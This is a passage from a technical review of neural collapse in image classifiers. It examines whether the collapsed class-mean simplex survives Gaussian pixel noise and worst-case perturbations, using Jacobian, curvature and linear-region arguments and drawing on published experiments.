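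The limit on each codeword's length still matters a little. If only the average squared length is fixed, which is closer to the penalty in the free-feature model, the simplex isn't always best. Steiner showed in 1994 that with seven or more codewords, placing two long ones opposite each other and the rest at the origin can do better. But Lazich and colleagues found that for seven codewords this happens only when the noise in each coordinate is at least about 22 times the typical codeword length. A classifier would be useless at that noise level, because the receiver is right only about 15% of the time, compared with 14% for blind guessing.

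### Equal singular values

The other argument comes from numerical analysis. Suppose we want to recover x from y = Mx, but y contains a little noise. Inverting M divides the part of y along each main direction by the singular value for that direction. If one singular value is 1 and another is 0.01, the noise along the second direction grows a hundredfold. If all the nonzero singular values are equal, inverting M scales the noise equally in all these directions. The matrix of simplex class means has equal nonzero singular values, from which Papyan and colleagues infer "a certain resistance to noise amplification".

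The analogy has a concrete meaning here, because the best squared-error classifier for collapsed features is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix of centred class means. In the three-class drawing with unit-length means, both singular values are 1.22, so the classifier multiplies feature noise by 0.82 in every direction. If the drawing is squeezed vertically to a tenth of its height, dogs and trucks nearly touch. The vertical singular value falls to 0.122, and the classifier multiplies vertical noise by 8.2. A shift of 0.087 in the features is then enough for a dog to be classified as a truck, compared with 0.87 for the simplex.

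Equal singular values rule out this kind of lopsidedness, but they don't set the scale. Shrinking the simplex tenfold keeps them equal but leaves the classes a tenth as far apart, which makes them easier to confuse. Perpendicular class means of equal length also have equal singular values, so the argument doesn't single out the simplex.

The argument also covers only the last layer's weight matrix. Papyan and colleagues relate it to earlier work on making networks stable by keeping the weight matrices close to orthogonal. One such method, Parseval networks, trains the linear and convolutional layers to have nearly equal singular values, and accuracy and resistance to worst-case perturbations both improved. Neural collapse equalizes the singular values of the last layer alone, and Papyan and colleagues describe the result as stability "in the last-layer". If ten earlier layers each double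 a disturbance in some direction, it reaches the features about a thousand times larger, and a last layer with exactly equal singular values passes it on.

### From pixels to features

In the theorem, the noise z has the same strength in every direction. There is no reason to expect noise in an image to reach the features that way, and the direction makes a very large difference.

With ten classes and 512 features, noise with standard deviation 0.2 in each coordinate typically moves a feature vector by about 4.5, three times the distance between two class means. This rarely changes the predicted label because only 9 of the 512 directions affect it. If the earlier layers concentrated a displacement of the same length in those 9 directions, the noise would have standard deviation 1.5 in each, and the chance of crossing the midpoint towards a given class would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about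 31%.

Uneven noise also makes the orientation of the simplex matter, whereas under the theorem all rotations are equally good. Suppose the noise in the three-class drawing is 0.4 horizontally and 0.1 vertically, and the linear rule is the best one for that noise. If one arrow points right, the most likely confusion between two classes has a probability of about one in a million. If the drawing is rotated so that the arrow points up, the simplex is still perfect, but the probability rises to 1.5%.

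A small example shows how little the features of clean images reveal about the effect of input noise. Each image is a single number x, and the two classes have one training image each, at x = −1 and x = 1. One network computes the feature h(x) = x, and another computes h(x) = x − 10 sin(πx). Both predict the class from the sign of h. The sine is zero at both training images, so both networks map them to exactly −1 and 1, a perfect two-class simplex with the best possible exponent.

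When Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 is added to x, the first network's features move by about 0.03, and a wrong label would require a deviation of 33 standard deviations. The second network multiplies small changes near the training images by about 32, so its features move by nearly 1, and about 15% of the noisy copies get the wrong label. Weight decay would probably favour the first network, but that depends on how training shapes the earlier layers, which neither argument deals with.

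NC1 does not by itself imply stability to input noise, because it concerns only the training images. Even the sine network satisfies it exactly, with no scatter within its classes. The argument that NC1 does imply stability is that a network that maps all cat photographs to one point must be insensitive to changes far larger than the noise. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) describes a version of this argument, in which collapse is an extreme form of robustness if the images of a class count as perturbations of their class mean. The paper also derives bounds on how far features move when the input changes slightly, and leaves open how these local bounds relate to the simplex.

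## Gaussian noise on the pixels

The coding theorem and the singular-value argument both concern noise at the last hidden layer. Su and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers well into the terminal phase, added Gaussian noise to the pixels of the training images and recomputed the four measures on the noisy copies. This is the most direct evidence on whether the arrangement survives input noise, but it was a side experiment in a study of worst-case perturbations. They included random perturbations of the same size to separate the effect of a perturbation's size from the effect of its direction.

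### Networks, images and noise

Su and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in their 2024 revision they added ImageNette, with images of 160 by 160 pixels. On each dataset they trained an 11-layer VGG and an 18-layer "pre-activation" ResNet, which applies the activation before each convolution instead of after it. They trained for 400 epochs using SGD with batches of 128 images. The learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, so the last 250 epochs ran at 0.001. They repeated each run three times and reported the mean and standard deviation.

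The code published by Su, Zhang and colleagues evaluates 400 saved networks, one per epoch. It computes accuracy, loss and the collapse measures on clean images, noisy images and images with worst-case perturbations. The plots show every fifth epoch. To make the noisy images, the code adds a separate random number to each pixel value, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this standard deviation equals 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

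### How large the noise is

A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so the typical length of the noise vector is √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. With this many values the length varies little, and about 95% of draws fall between 1.69 and 1.78. In the main experiment, the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The longest perturbation this allows is also 1.74, which requires changing every value by the full 8/255. A second set of experiments capped the total length of the attacker's perturbation at 128/255, or about 0.50. The noise is about 3.5 times as long.

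The two perturbations have the same length, but it is distributed differently over the pixels. Gaussian noise changes about a third of the values (roughly 975) by more than the attacker's limit of 8/255, and the largest single change is typically about 30/255. Noise drawn uniformly from the attacker's allowed range, −8/255 to 8/255, would have a length of only about 1.0. The comparison therefore doesn't favour the Gaussian noise by making it small.

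The noise is small compared with the images. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, eight times that of the noise. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs are typically a little under 20 apart, and a noisy copy is about a tenth of that distance from its original. ImageNette images have 76,800 values each, so the same noise has a length of about 8.7, although each pixel is no noisier than in CIFAR-10.

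These figures assume that the noise is added to pixel values between 0 and 1, before normalisation. Su and colleagues normalise the images by subtracting the average pixel value of the training set and dividing by the standard deviation, but their paper doesn't state whether they add the noise before or after this step. If they added it after, the noise would be only about 2/255 on the original scale, with a length of 0.44 instead of 1.74.

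Su and colleagues probably added the noise before normalising the pixel values. They describe it as having the same variance as the worst-case perturbation, which is true only if both are on the same scale. For the attacks they used the code for *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), which adds the perturbation to pixel values between 0 and 1, clips the result to that range, and then normalises it. Their scripts also take many of the same command-line options as that code. If they added the noise in the same way, clipping removed a little of it, since a pure white pixel can only get darker and a pure black one can only get lighter. The evidence for this order is indirect, and if they added the noise after normalising, it was four times weaker.

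### Noisy and clean curves

In the standardly trained networks, all the measures converged for clean training images, as expected. Su and colleagues called collapse on the noisy copies "slightly attenuated". They reported similar conclusions on CIFAR-100. In networks trained on worst-case perturbations, the clean and noisy curves coincided.

They give no numbers for the noisy images in the text or the captions, so the only evidence is the plotted curves and the word "slightly". How large a change the curves could hide depends on the scale of the axis. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, NC1 fell from 21.3 to 0.034 during training. If noise doubled the final value, it would undo 0.2% of that fall on a linear axis and 11% on a logarithmic one.

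Zhao and colleagues note that each measure has its own scale. In their experiments, the smallest values of NC2 and NC3 were around 0.1, while NC1 could be ten times smaller, so an increase of 0.05 would be very large for NC1 and modest for the other two. They propose judging each measure by where it falls between its value in the untrained network and the lowest value in any of the runs. Su and colleagues' values under noise would be more informative on such a scale.

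Even doubling NC1 would have little effect on the predicted labels, though. Suppose the centred class means of ten classes form a simplex and have length 1, and the clean NC1 is 0.05 by the formula of Papyan and colleagues. If noise adds independent scatter with standard deviation s in each of the nine directions that the means span, NC1 rises by 8.1s², so it doubles at s ≈ 0.079. Each class mean is 0.745 from the nearest decision boundary, more than nine times s.

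A network can have perfectly collapsed features on clean images and still magnify small pixel changes, as the one-dimensional network with the sine term does. The feature-noise arguments don't rule this out, but in the experiment the trained VGG and ResNet networks did not magnify random pixel changes of length 1.74. Their earlier layers kept the noise in the features small, or at least the part of it that the measures detect.

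### Shifts that the measures miss

Su and colleagues recomputed the class means on the noisy images, so noise that shifts all the features by the same vector doesn't change NC1, NC2 or NC3, and it changes NC4 only if the shift is large enough to change the predicted labels. In the ten-class simplex above, with fully collapsed classes, any common shift shorter than 0.745, about three quarters of the length of a centred class mean, would leave all four measures unchanged.

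Random noise can produce a common shift even though it averages to zero in the pixels. A ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input, so noise can raise its output more easily than lower it. If the unit's input is exactly zero on a clean image, noise with standard deviation s at that input raises the unit's average output from 0 to about 0.4s. The average outputs of units across a layer can all rise in this way, for every class.

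The non-centred angular distance defined by Su and colleagues could reveal such a drift, but they plotted it for worst-case perturbations and not for Gaussian noise. The distance between the features of each noisy copy and those of its original would be even more informative.

The pseudo-inverse version of NC1 also ignores scatter outside the span of the class means, and no single number describes the pattern of the scatter. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto found that their graph-based measure of within-class variability rose as NC1 fell on three of the four datasets they used, with a rank correlation of about −0.9. Noise might also change the pattern of the scatter without changing NC1 much.

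### One level of noise, on images the network has seen

Su and colleagues tested only one level of Gaussian noise. They did vary the strength of the worst-case perturbation, and the measures got steadily worse as it increased.

If the features respond in proportion to the noise, the scatter that noise adds to NC1 grows with the square of the noise's standard deviation. The last column of the table uses this rule to extrapolate from the one noise level for CIFAR-10. It assumes that the clean NC1 is 0.05 and that noise at 8/255 adds a tenth of that, which would fit "slightly".

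| Standard deviation of noise | Typical length | Relative to the spread of pixel values | NC1 under the square rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.050 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.051 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.13 | 0.055 |
| 16/255 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.070 |
| 32/255 | 7.0 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 64/255 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 0.37 |

In the last row, the noise varies as much as the pixel values. If the scatter were Gaussian and equal in all nine directions, an NC1 of 0.37 would correspond to an error rate of only about 0.2%. Standardly trained classifiers do far worse on such noisy images, so the square rule must fail somewhere in the table, but the measurement at 8/255 does not show where.

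The noise benchmark is also measured on training images. Su and colleagues tracked the same measures on test images, but they describe those results only for clean and worst-case inputs. Clean test features don't collapse, so for test images it is more useful to measure how far noise moves the features and whether the label changes. Test images are probably more sensitive to noise because more of them lie close to a decision boundary, but the experiment doesn't estimate their sensitivity.

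The Gaussian baseline also does not show that collapse causes the stability, because all the standardly trained networks collapsed, leaving no uncollapsed network to compare them with. Su and colleagues did train some networks that fitted their training data without forming a simplex, using TRADES, a method that penalises differences between a network's predictions for an image and for its perturbed copy. They did not run the Gaussian baseline on these networks because there was no simplex to test. If noise moved these networks' features just as little compared with the distances between classes, collapse would be an unlikely explanation for the stability. However, TRADES trains on perturbed images, so a fairer comparison would use standardly trained networks that collapse to different degrees, like the ones Zhao and colleagues obtained by changing the optimiser.

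### The missing sweep

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the Gaussian test at other noise levels, on test images or with transformers. The closest is *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025), which reports NC1 across the layers of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C, two standard sets of corrupted test images. For comparison, it also reports NC1 on ordinary CIFAR-10 validation images. The corrupted sets cover a wider range of corruptions than the Gaussian test, but the network wasn't trained on these images, so the results don't measure how noise changes features that had collapsed.

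The experiment that would fill the gap needs little compute because it involves no new training. One could run the saved networks at the six noise levels in the table, with perhaps ten noisy copies of each of the 50,000 training images. That makes 3 million images per network, equivalent to 60 passes through the training set without weight updates.

Several copies per image are worth the extra computation because they split the within-class covariance into two parts:

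Σ_W(σ) = Cov[h̄(x)] + E[Cov(h(x + δ))]

Here δ is noise with standard deviation σ, and h̄(x) is the average feature vector of the noisy copies of image x. The first term is the scatter of these averages around their class mean, and the second is the scatter of each image's copies around their own average. One copy per image gives only the sum of the two terms, but with ten copies one can estimate them separately. One can also obtain the common shift directly by averaging h̄(x) − h(x) over all images, where h(x) is the clean feature vector.

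The sweep should measure NC1 by both the pseudo-inverse formula and the trace ratio, along with accuracy and the matching rate with clean class means. On logarithmic axes, the increase in NC1 plotted against σ would be a straight line of slope 2 as long as the square rule holds. Above the noise level where the line bends, the features no longer respond in proportion to the noise.

Noise should be added to the pixels before normalisation, and a second run without clipping would show how much clipping matters at higher noise levels. Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values using averages stored during training. These averages should stay fixed, because recomputing them on noisy batches would cancel part of any common shift.

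The same procedure would work on test images, with each noisy copy paired with its clean original and the class means taken from clean training images. The noise test on transformers would need networks trained long enough to collapse, and could start from models like those that Súkeník and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10.

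## Why small random noise moves the features so little

Su and colleagues added Gaussian noise to training images, and the collapse measures barely changed. This is mostly because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, but the ten class means differ along only nine directions in feature space, so a random perturbation has only a small component along the pixel changes that affect those nine.

### The linear approximation

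Let δ be the noise added to the pixels of an image x. If the noise is small enough, the features respond in proportion to it:

h(x + δ) ≈ h(x) + Jδ

J is the Jacobian at x, a table with a row for each feature and a column for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which its row's feature changes with its column's pixel value.

The noise averages to zero, and it is independent across pixels with standard deviation σ. The features of many noisy copies of x therefore scatter around h(x) with covariance σ²JJᵀ. Averaging over all training images gives

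Σ_W(σ) ≈ Σ_W(0) + σ²A, where A is the average of JJᵀ.

In this approximation the class means don't move, so Σ_B stays the same and

NC1(σ) ≈ NC1(0) + σ² Tr(AΣ_B⁺)/C.

This gives the square rule used earlier to extrapolate from one noise level to others. The trace ratio follows the same rule but rises by σ² Tr(A)/Tr(Σ_B), where Tr(A) is the average sum of the squared entries of J over all feature directions, not only those in the span of the class means.

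The earlier extrapolation assumed that noise at 8/255 raises NC1 from 0.050 to 0.055. For ten classes whose centred means have unit length and form a simplex, that rise equals 0.9σ² times the average sum of squared entries of the part of J that acts within the span of the means. The average sum would be about 5.6, so a noisy copy would typically move about 0.075 within the span. The nearest decision boundary is 0.745 away, ten times as far.

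### Nine directions out of 3,072

The part of J that acts within the span has only nine independent rows, so a perturbation at right angles to the nine directions they span in pixel space has no first-order effect on the position of the features relative to the class means. Noise with σ = 8/255 has a typical length of 1.74, but its component along those nine directions is typically only 3σ, or 0.094, which accounts for 0.3% of the squared length.

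An attacker can put the whole length of a perturbation into the most sensitive of the nine directions. The ratio of the worst-case displacement to the typical random one, for the same length in pixels, is

√(d/r)

where d is the number of pixel values and r is the sum of the squared singular values of this part of J divided by the largest of them. If J stretches all nine directions equally, r is 9. If one direction dominates, r is close to 1.

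| Images | Nine equal directions (r = 9) | r = 3 | One dominant direction (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3,072 values | 18 | 32 | 55 |
| ImageNette, 76,800 values | 92 | 160 | 277 |

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a worst-case perturbation moves the features along the directions spanned by the class means at least about 18 times as far as typical random noise of the same size. This minimum ratio falls as the number of classes grows. On CIFAR-100, where the class means span 99 directions, it is only 5.6.

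The same Jacobian can thus be harmless under random noise but let an attacker change the predicted class. In the example above, a worst-case perturbation of length 1.74 would move the features by at least 1.38 within the span. This movement may not be towards another class, but averaging over the nine other classes shows that an attacker can always push the features at least 0.97 towards one of them, past the boundary at 0.745. Limiting the attacker to changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value reduces this push by about a fifth if the sensitivities to individual pixels are roughly Gaussian, which is still enough to cross the boundary.

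All of this holds only in the linear approximation. The approximation is more reliable for the noise, which moves the features by a tenth of the distance to the boundary, than for an attack that moves them most of the way to another class. A network's slopes can change a lot along the path of such an attack, so Su and colleagues recomputed the gradient at each of the ten small steps in their attacks.

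In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU networks on MNIST and tracked 1/r for the Jacobian of the class scores, which is the largest squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. With weight decay, or with a penalty on the size of the Jacobian, 1/r moved towards 1 during training. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the ratio would approach 28. The Jacobian of the features has the same r in a fully collapsed network, because the scores are then a rescaled copy of the features' coordinates within the span, but Walker and colleagues did not check whether their networks had collapsed. The two-layer formula of Min and colleagues has r = 1, since only one direction in pixel space affects an image's features.

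### Why the class means still drift

The next term in the expansion of feature i is ½δᵀH_iδ, where H_i is the matrix of the feature's second derivatives. Unlike the linear term, it can move the class means, because its average over the noise is ½σ² Tr(H_i) rather than zero.

The scatter of the copies grows in proportion to σ and the drift in proportion to σ², so at low noise the scatter is larger than the drift. Differences in drift between images of the same class also widen the class, but in a collapsed network this contribution to Σ_W grows in proportion to σ⁴.

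In a ReLU network the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Such a network divides pixel space into linear regions, within each of which the same units are active and the features are an exactly linear function of the pixels, plus a constant. The whole second-order effect comes from copies that cross into another region, where some unit has switched on or off. The average rise of 0.4s in the output of a ReLU unit whose clean input is exactly zero, where s is the standard deviation of the noise at that input, shrinks quickly as the clean input moves away from zero:

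| Distance of clean input from zero | Average rise in output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40s |
| s | 0.083s |
| 2s | 0.0085s |
| 3s | 0.0004s |

Only units close to switching contribute much to the drift. If a unit's clean inputs follow a standard Gaussian across images, its average output rises by about 0.5% when s is 0.1 and by 41% when s is 1. The drift at low noise therefore depends mainly on how many region boundaries lie close to the training images, which researchers have measured directly.

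### How far a random push must go to change a label

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared how large random and worst-case noise must be to change the predicted label. Their theorem does not involve features, so it applies to any classifier with smooth decision boundaries.

Let r* be the shortest perturbation that changes the network's label for an image. Its length is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. Let r_S be the shortest label-changing perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional pixel space. If m equals d, r_S is the worst-case perturbation r*. If m is 1, the attacker can only choose how far to move along a random line, which is the random-noise case. Fawzi and colleagues call the cases in between semi-random noise.

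For a linear classifier,

‖r_S‖ ≈ √(d/m) ‖r*‖

because a random m-dimensional subspace contains about m/d of the squared length of the direction that leads straight to the boundary. A random direction on CIFAR-10 must go about 55 times as far as the worst case. This matches the ratio for r = 1, since a single flat boundary has only one direction that matters.

Curved boundaries complicate this. Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature κ of the boundary between two classes as 1/R, where R is the radius of the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at any chosen point, taking the worst such point. If

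κ‖r‖ ≤ (0.2/ζ₂)(m/d)

for every class whose boundary is reasonably close, where r is the shortest perturbation to that class, then with high probability

0.875 √ζ₁ √(d/m) ‖r*‖ ≤ ‖r_S‖ ≤ 1.45 √ζ₂ √(d/m) ‖r*‖.

The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and on the accepted failure probability. In the setting that Fawzi and colleagues plot, both lie between 0.8 and 1.3 when m is at least 250.

Curvature matters because random noise is long and mostly parallel to the boundary. If the boundary has curvature κ and bends towards the image, moving a distance L parallel to it brings it closer by about κL²/2. Suppose an image is 0.2 from the boundary and the noise has its usual length of 1.74. The noise component towards the boundary is about 0.031 and rarely exceeds 0.094. Below that, the label doesn't change if the bend brings the boundary closer by less than the remaining 0.106. This requires a radius of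 curvature of at least about 14, or 70 times the distance to the boundary.

The theorem requires far more than this for a single random direction. With ten classes and a 95% guarantee, ζ₂ is about 2.7 million, and the radius must be about 40 billion times the distance to the boundary. The requirement is so strict because the theorem also proves an upper limit, and a random line may run almost parallel to the boundary and reach it only very far away. By the lower limit, random noise on CIFAR-10 must be at least about 11 times as long as the worst-case noise to reach the boundary. The theorem is much more useful for subspaces with a few hundred dimensions.

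Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 test images for each of four networks: small LeNet networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two VGG networks on ImageNet. They searched for the shortest label-changing perturbation in random subspaces, from the full space down to a hundredth of its dimensions. At a hundredth, the formula predicts a length ten times the worst case, and the average measured length was 4% to 10% above that. The standard deviation was 34% for MNIST and 6% to 8% for the ImageNet networks. The results support the formula, but the smallest subspace on CIFAR-10 still had about 30 dimensions, so they don't test pure random noise. In plots of three networks, the boundaries near randomly chosen images also looked nearly flat, except where the boundaries of two classes met.

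The semi-random result shows that a network that resists random noise can still be vulnerable to small perturbations chosen within a random subspace. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the worst-case one, which can still be too small to see. In one demonstration, the subspace was spanned by shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and a combination of them changed a network's label without visibly changing the picture.

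In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) define a classifier's stability as the average distance from an input to its decision boundary. They prove that, on data with some unavoidable error and under a condition on how the inputs spread out, a classifier that fits its n training examples with only about n parameters must be unstable. High stability requires on the order of nd parameters, where d is the dimension of the data. For CIFAR-10 this is about 150 million if d is the number of pixel values, and fewer if the images vary along fewer dimensions. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, stability rose with network width.

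For about n parameters, the limit on the average distance to the decision boundary shrinks like 1/√d as the dimension d grows. Fawzi and colleagues' factor of √d for random noise cancels this dependence on d. A network could therefore be very close to its decision boundary everywhere and still withstand random noise of substantial length without contradicting the theorem.

### Noise that fades from layer to layer

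The Jacobian of the features combines all the hidden layers, so it doesn't show where the noise disappears. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) looked at this layer by layer in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*. They trained a 19-layer VGG on CIFAR-10 for 299 epochs, to 100% training accuracy and 92.45% validation accuracy. They then added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer, scaled to 10% of that input's length, and compared the outputs of all later layers with and without it. The relative error fell rapidly as the noise passed up the network. If Su and colleagues added their noise before normalisation, its relative size was similar, at about 13% of the length of a normalised image.

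A calculation for a single layer shows how this can happen. Let M be a weight matrix and x its input. If the noise is independent in each coordinate and has the same average squared length as x, then the average squared error in the output, relative to the squared length of Mx, is

ψ/k, with ψ = ‖M‖_F² ‖x‖² / ‖Mx‖².

Here k is the number of inputs to the layer and ‖M‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of M. Arora and colleagues call ψ the noise sensitivity, and show that it is at least the sum of M's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. ψ is low when x lies along directions that M stretches strongly, because the noise spreads over all directions and M shrinks most of it relative to x.

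For noise at 10% of the input's length, the relative error after the layer is 10% × √(ψ/k). With k = 512 inputs and ψ = 20, one layer would cut the error to about 2%. If x pointed in a random direction, ψ would be about 512 and the error would stay at 10%. The noise shrinks relative to the signal because training aligns the weights with the signal. Arora and colleagues found that training made the layers of the VGG much less sensitive to noise than layers with random weights of the same scale, especially from the eighth layer up, where most of the parameters are.

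The one-layer calculation leaves out the effect of ReLU units switching on or off when noise is added. Arora and colleagues measured the departure from linear behaviour in the trained VGG and found it small enough for their purpose, which was to show that a noise-stable network can be compressed into one with far fewer parameters and to use this to bound its error on new images.

The relative error can also make a network look more stable than it is, because it compares the displacement with the length of the whole feature vector, including the global mean, which doesn't help to separate classes. If the global mean has length 5 and the centred class means have length 1, a displacement of 0.1 is a relative error of about 2% but is 10% of the length of a centred class mean.

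Arora and colleagues didn't measure collapse, although their VGG was far into the terminal phase. Su and colleagues and Tirer and colleagues found that the scatter between different images of a class also shrinks with depth. A layer that stretches the directions separating the classes and shrinks the rest would produce both trends, but whether that is the common cause is untested. Su and colleagues describe their layer-by-layer results only for clean and attacked images. The scatter of the attacked images shrinks about as fast as that of the clean ones in the early layers, but not in the last.

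One comparison counts against the idea that collapse causes noise stability. Arora and colleagues trained two AlexNets, an older type of convolutional network, to 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, one with the real labels and one with shuffled labels. The network with shuffled labels was more sensitive to noise in the layers they examined. Zhou and colleagues point to experiments in which networks collapse on random labels too, so a network can probably collapse on its training images without becoming as stable as one trained on real labels. Nobody seems to have measured both collapse and noise stability in the same pair of networks.

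### Linear regions that move away from the training images

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, counted the region boundaries that pass close to training images. They placed a small 25-dimensional shape around each image, usually with a radius of 0.005, and counted the units in each layer whose input changed sign between the shape's corners. They call this count local complexity.

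The count usually fell at the start of training, rose until the network fitted its training images, and fell again much later. In this last phase, the boundaries moved away from the images and gathered near the decision boundary. Humayun and colleagues call this region migration and link it to delayed robustness, in which a network starts to withstand worst-case perturbations long after it has learned to classify ordinary images. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 began to withstand them after about 10,000 steps, and after 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on attacked test images as on clean ones.

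Su and colleagues trained their standard networks for about 156,000 steps, and attacks still reduced accuracy to near zero. Humayun and colleagues found delayed robustness, possibly because they left out batch normalisation. When they put it back, the robustness disappeared or came much later. They argue that batch normalisation pulls region boundaries towards the training data. ResNets normally include it, so region migration is unlikely to explain why Su and colleagues' networks were stable under noise.

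Humayun and colleagues also counted boundaries at a much smaller scale than the noise. The noise in a CIFAR image has length 1.74, more than 300 times the usual radius of the shapes they used. A low count shows that the network is linear very close to an image, but there may still be many boundaries between the image and a noisy copy. Humayun and colleagues did find that counts at larger and smaller radii followed similar trends.

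With fewer boundaries, the class means would drift less and the linear approximation would hold for stronger noise. But a linear function can still be steep, so a large region around an image doesn't guarantee a small Jacobian. For a ReLU network with one output, *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025) bounds the average length of the gradient by the density of region boundaries near the data, times a factor that depends on how strongly the later layers can stretch their inputs. In a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, both the density and the average gradient fell late in training while robustness to attacks rose. With other scales of the initial weights, the density and the gradient didn't always change together, which the bound allows because the stretching factor can also change.

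The effect of weight decay is less clear. Patel and Montúfar bounded the density of regions by the size of the weights, and found that the density was usually lower with heavier weight decay. Humayun and colleagues found that weight decay could speed up or delay region migration, depending on the amount.

Walker and colleagues focus on the direction of the Jacobian rather than the number of regions. Suppose the class scores near an image x are c(vᵀx), with no constant term, so that only one direction v in pixel space affects them. A perturbation δ can then change the label only if vᵀ(x + δ) and vᵀx have opposite signs. The shortest such δ has length vᵀx/‖v‖, which is largest when v points along x. In that case, an attacker would have to cancel the whole image, as long as the scores keep the same formula.

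Walker and colleagues propose a penalty on the size of the network's Jacobian to make it align with the training points sooner. They also report one of the few tests with random noise, though not on photographs. Each input had 40,000 values, of which only two determined the class, and they added Gaussian noise of several sizes to the other 39,998. The alignment between a training point and the Jacobian tracked how well the network withstood the noise. Standard training doesn't keep the Jacobian bounded, they point out, and in their two-class MNIST network the summary of it that they measured kept growing. That isn't necessarily a problem for NC1, since the class means may be moving apart too.

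### The Jacobian and collapse in the same networks

The size of the Jacobian is the only one of these explanations that researchers have tested together with neural collapse, and they used clean images. *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo, 2024) defines a network's geometric complexity as the average sum of squared entries of its feature Jacobian. This equals Tr(A), so multiplying it by σ² gives the total scatter that small noise adds.

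For many distributions of inputs, the variance of the features is at most a constant c times the geometric complexity. The upper limit on the variance within each class, divided by the squared distance between class means, therefore falls as the Jacobian shrinks. A network with a small Jacobian and well-separated means must be close to collapse, but a network close to collapse need not have a small Jacobian, as the one-dimensional network with the sine term shows.

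Munn and colleagues trained a VGG-13 on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps, with five random seeds, and varied the learning rate, batch size and weight penalty one at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and heavier penalties all lowered both the geometric complexity and the within-class scatter. They saw the same pattern with other networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Because these settings could also affect collapse without changing geometric complexity, they penalised the Jacobian directly, at three strengths. Collapse again increased with the penalty, but this experiment used a single seed and penalised the Jacobian of the class scores, because penalising the feature Jacobian would have taken too much compute.

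Munn and colleagues estimated c at about 1,000 for the VGG-13 by comparing the two sides of their inequality. The clean scatter must therefore have been at least about 1,000 times the geometric complexity at some point in those runs. Noise at 8/255 adds at most 0.02 times the geometric complexity on either pixel scale, so it would add about 0.002% to the clean scatter. This is a rough estimate, and a more fully collapsed network would have less clean scatter to mask the noise. Still, the estimate fits the nearly identical curves that Su and colleagues saw.

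| Study | What it measured | Collapse in the same networks | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munn and colleagues | Size of the feature Jacobian | Yes | None |
| Su and colleagues | Collapse measures only | Yes | Gaussian and worst-case, on pixels |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Length needed to change the label | No | Worst-case within random subspaces |
| Arora and colleagues | Error passed on by each layer | No | Gaussian, on a layer's input |
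| Humayun and colleagues | Region boundaries near images | No | Worst-case, on pixels |
| Patel and Montúfar | Region density and gradient length | No | Worst-case, on pixels |
| Walker and colleagues | Rank and direction of the Jacobian | No | Gaussian, on artificial data |

Humayun and colleagues mention a possible connection between region migration and neural collapse but do not explore it, and Patel and Montúfar cite collapse as motivation. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) connects delayed improvement on new inputs to shrinking within-class variance. It shows that the variance over all possible images of a class differs from the variance over its n_c training images by an amount that falls like 1/√n_c. This result concerns new images rather than noisy ones, and it includes a factor for how much the layers could stretch their inputs,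 which may be large. It is therefore still an inference that noise fading across layers, or region boundaries retreating, leads to a collapsed simplex that survives pixel noise.

The calculation from the Jacobian would be easy to check on networks like those of Su and colleagues. Finding the part of J that acts within the span takes nine backward passes per image, one for each direction. For all 50,000 training images that is 450,000 passes, about as much computation as nine epochs of training. The result predicts the rise in NC1 at any low noise level without fitted parameters, and it gives r, and therefore the worst-case ratio, for every image. If the measured NC1 at 8/255 were well above the prediction, the noise would already be strong enough for region crossings to matter.

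## Worst-case perturbations of the same size

Papyan and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks become harder to fool with worst-case perturbations as collapse proceeds. Su and colleagues later found that attacks on collapsed networks break the collapsed arrangement, even with perturbations no larger than the nearly harmless Gaussian noise. The two results are compatible because most of the robustness gains reported in 2020 were small compared with the attacks Su and colleagues used.

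### The DeepFool measurements

Papyan and colleagues drew 100 test images for each of their 21 combinations of dataset and network. For each image they searched for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, divided its length by the length of the image, and averaged the ratios. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, the median increase in this measure was 0.0252 and the mean increase was 0.2452.

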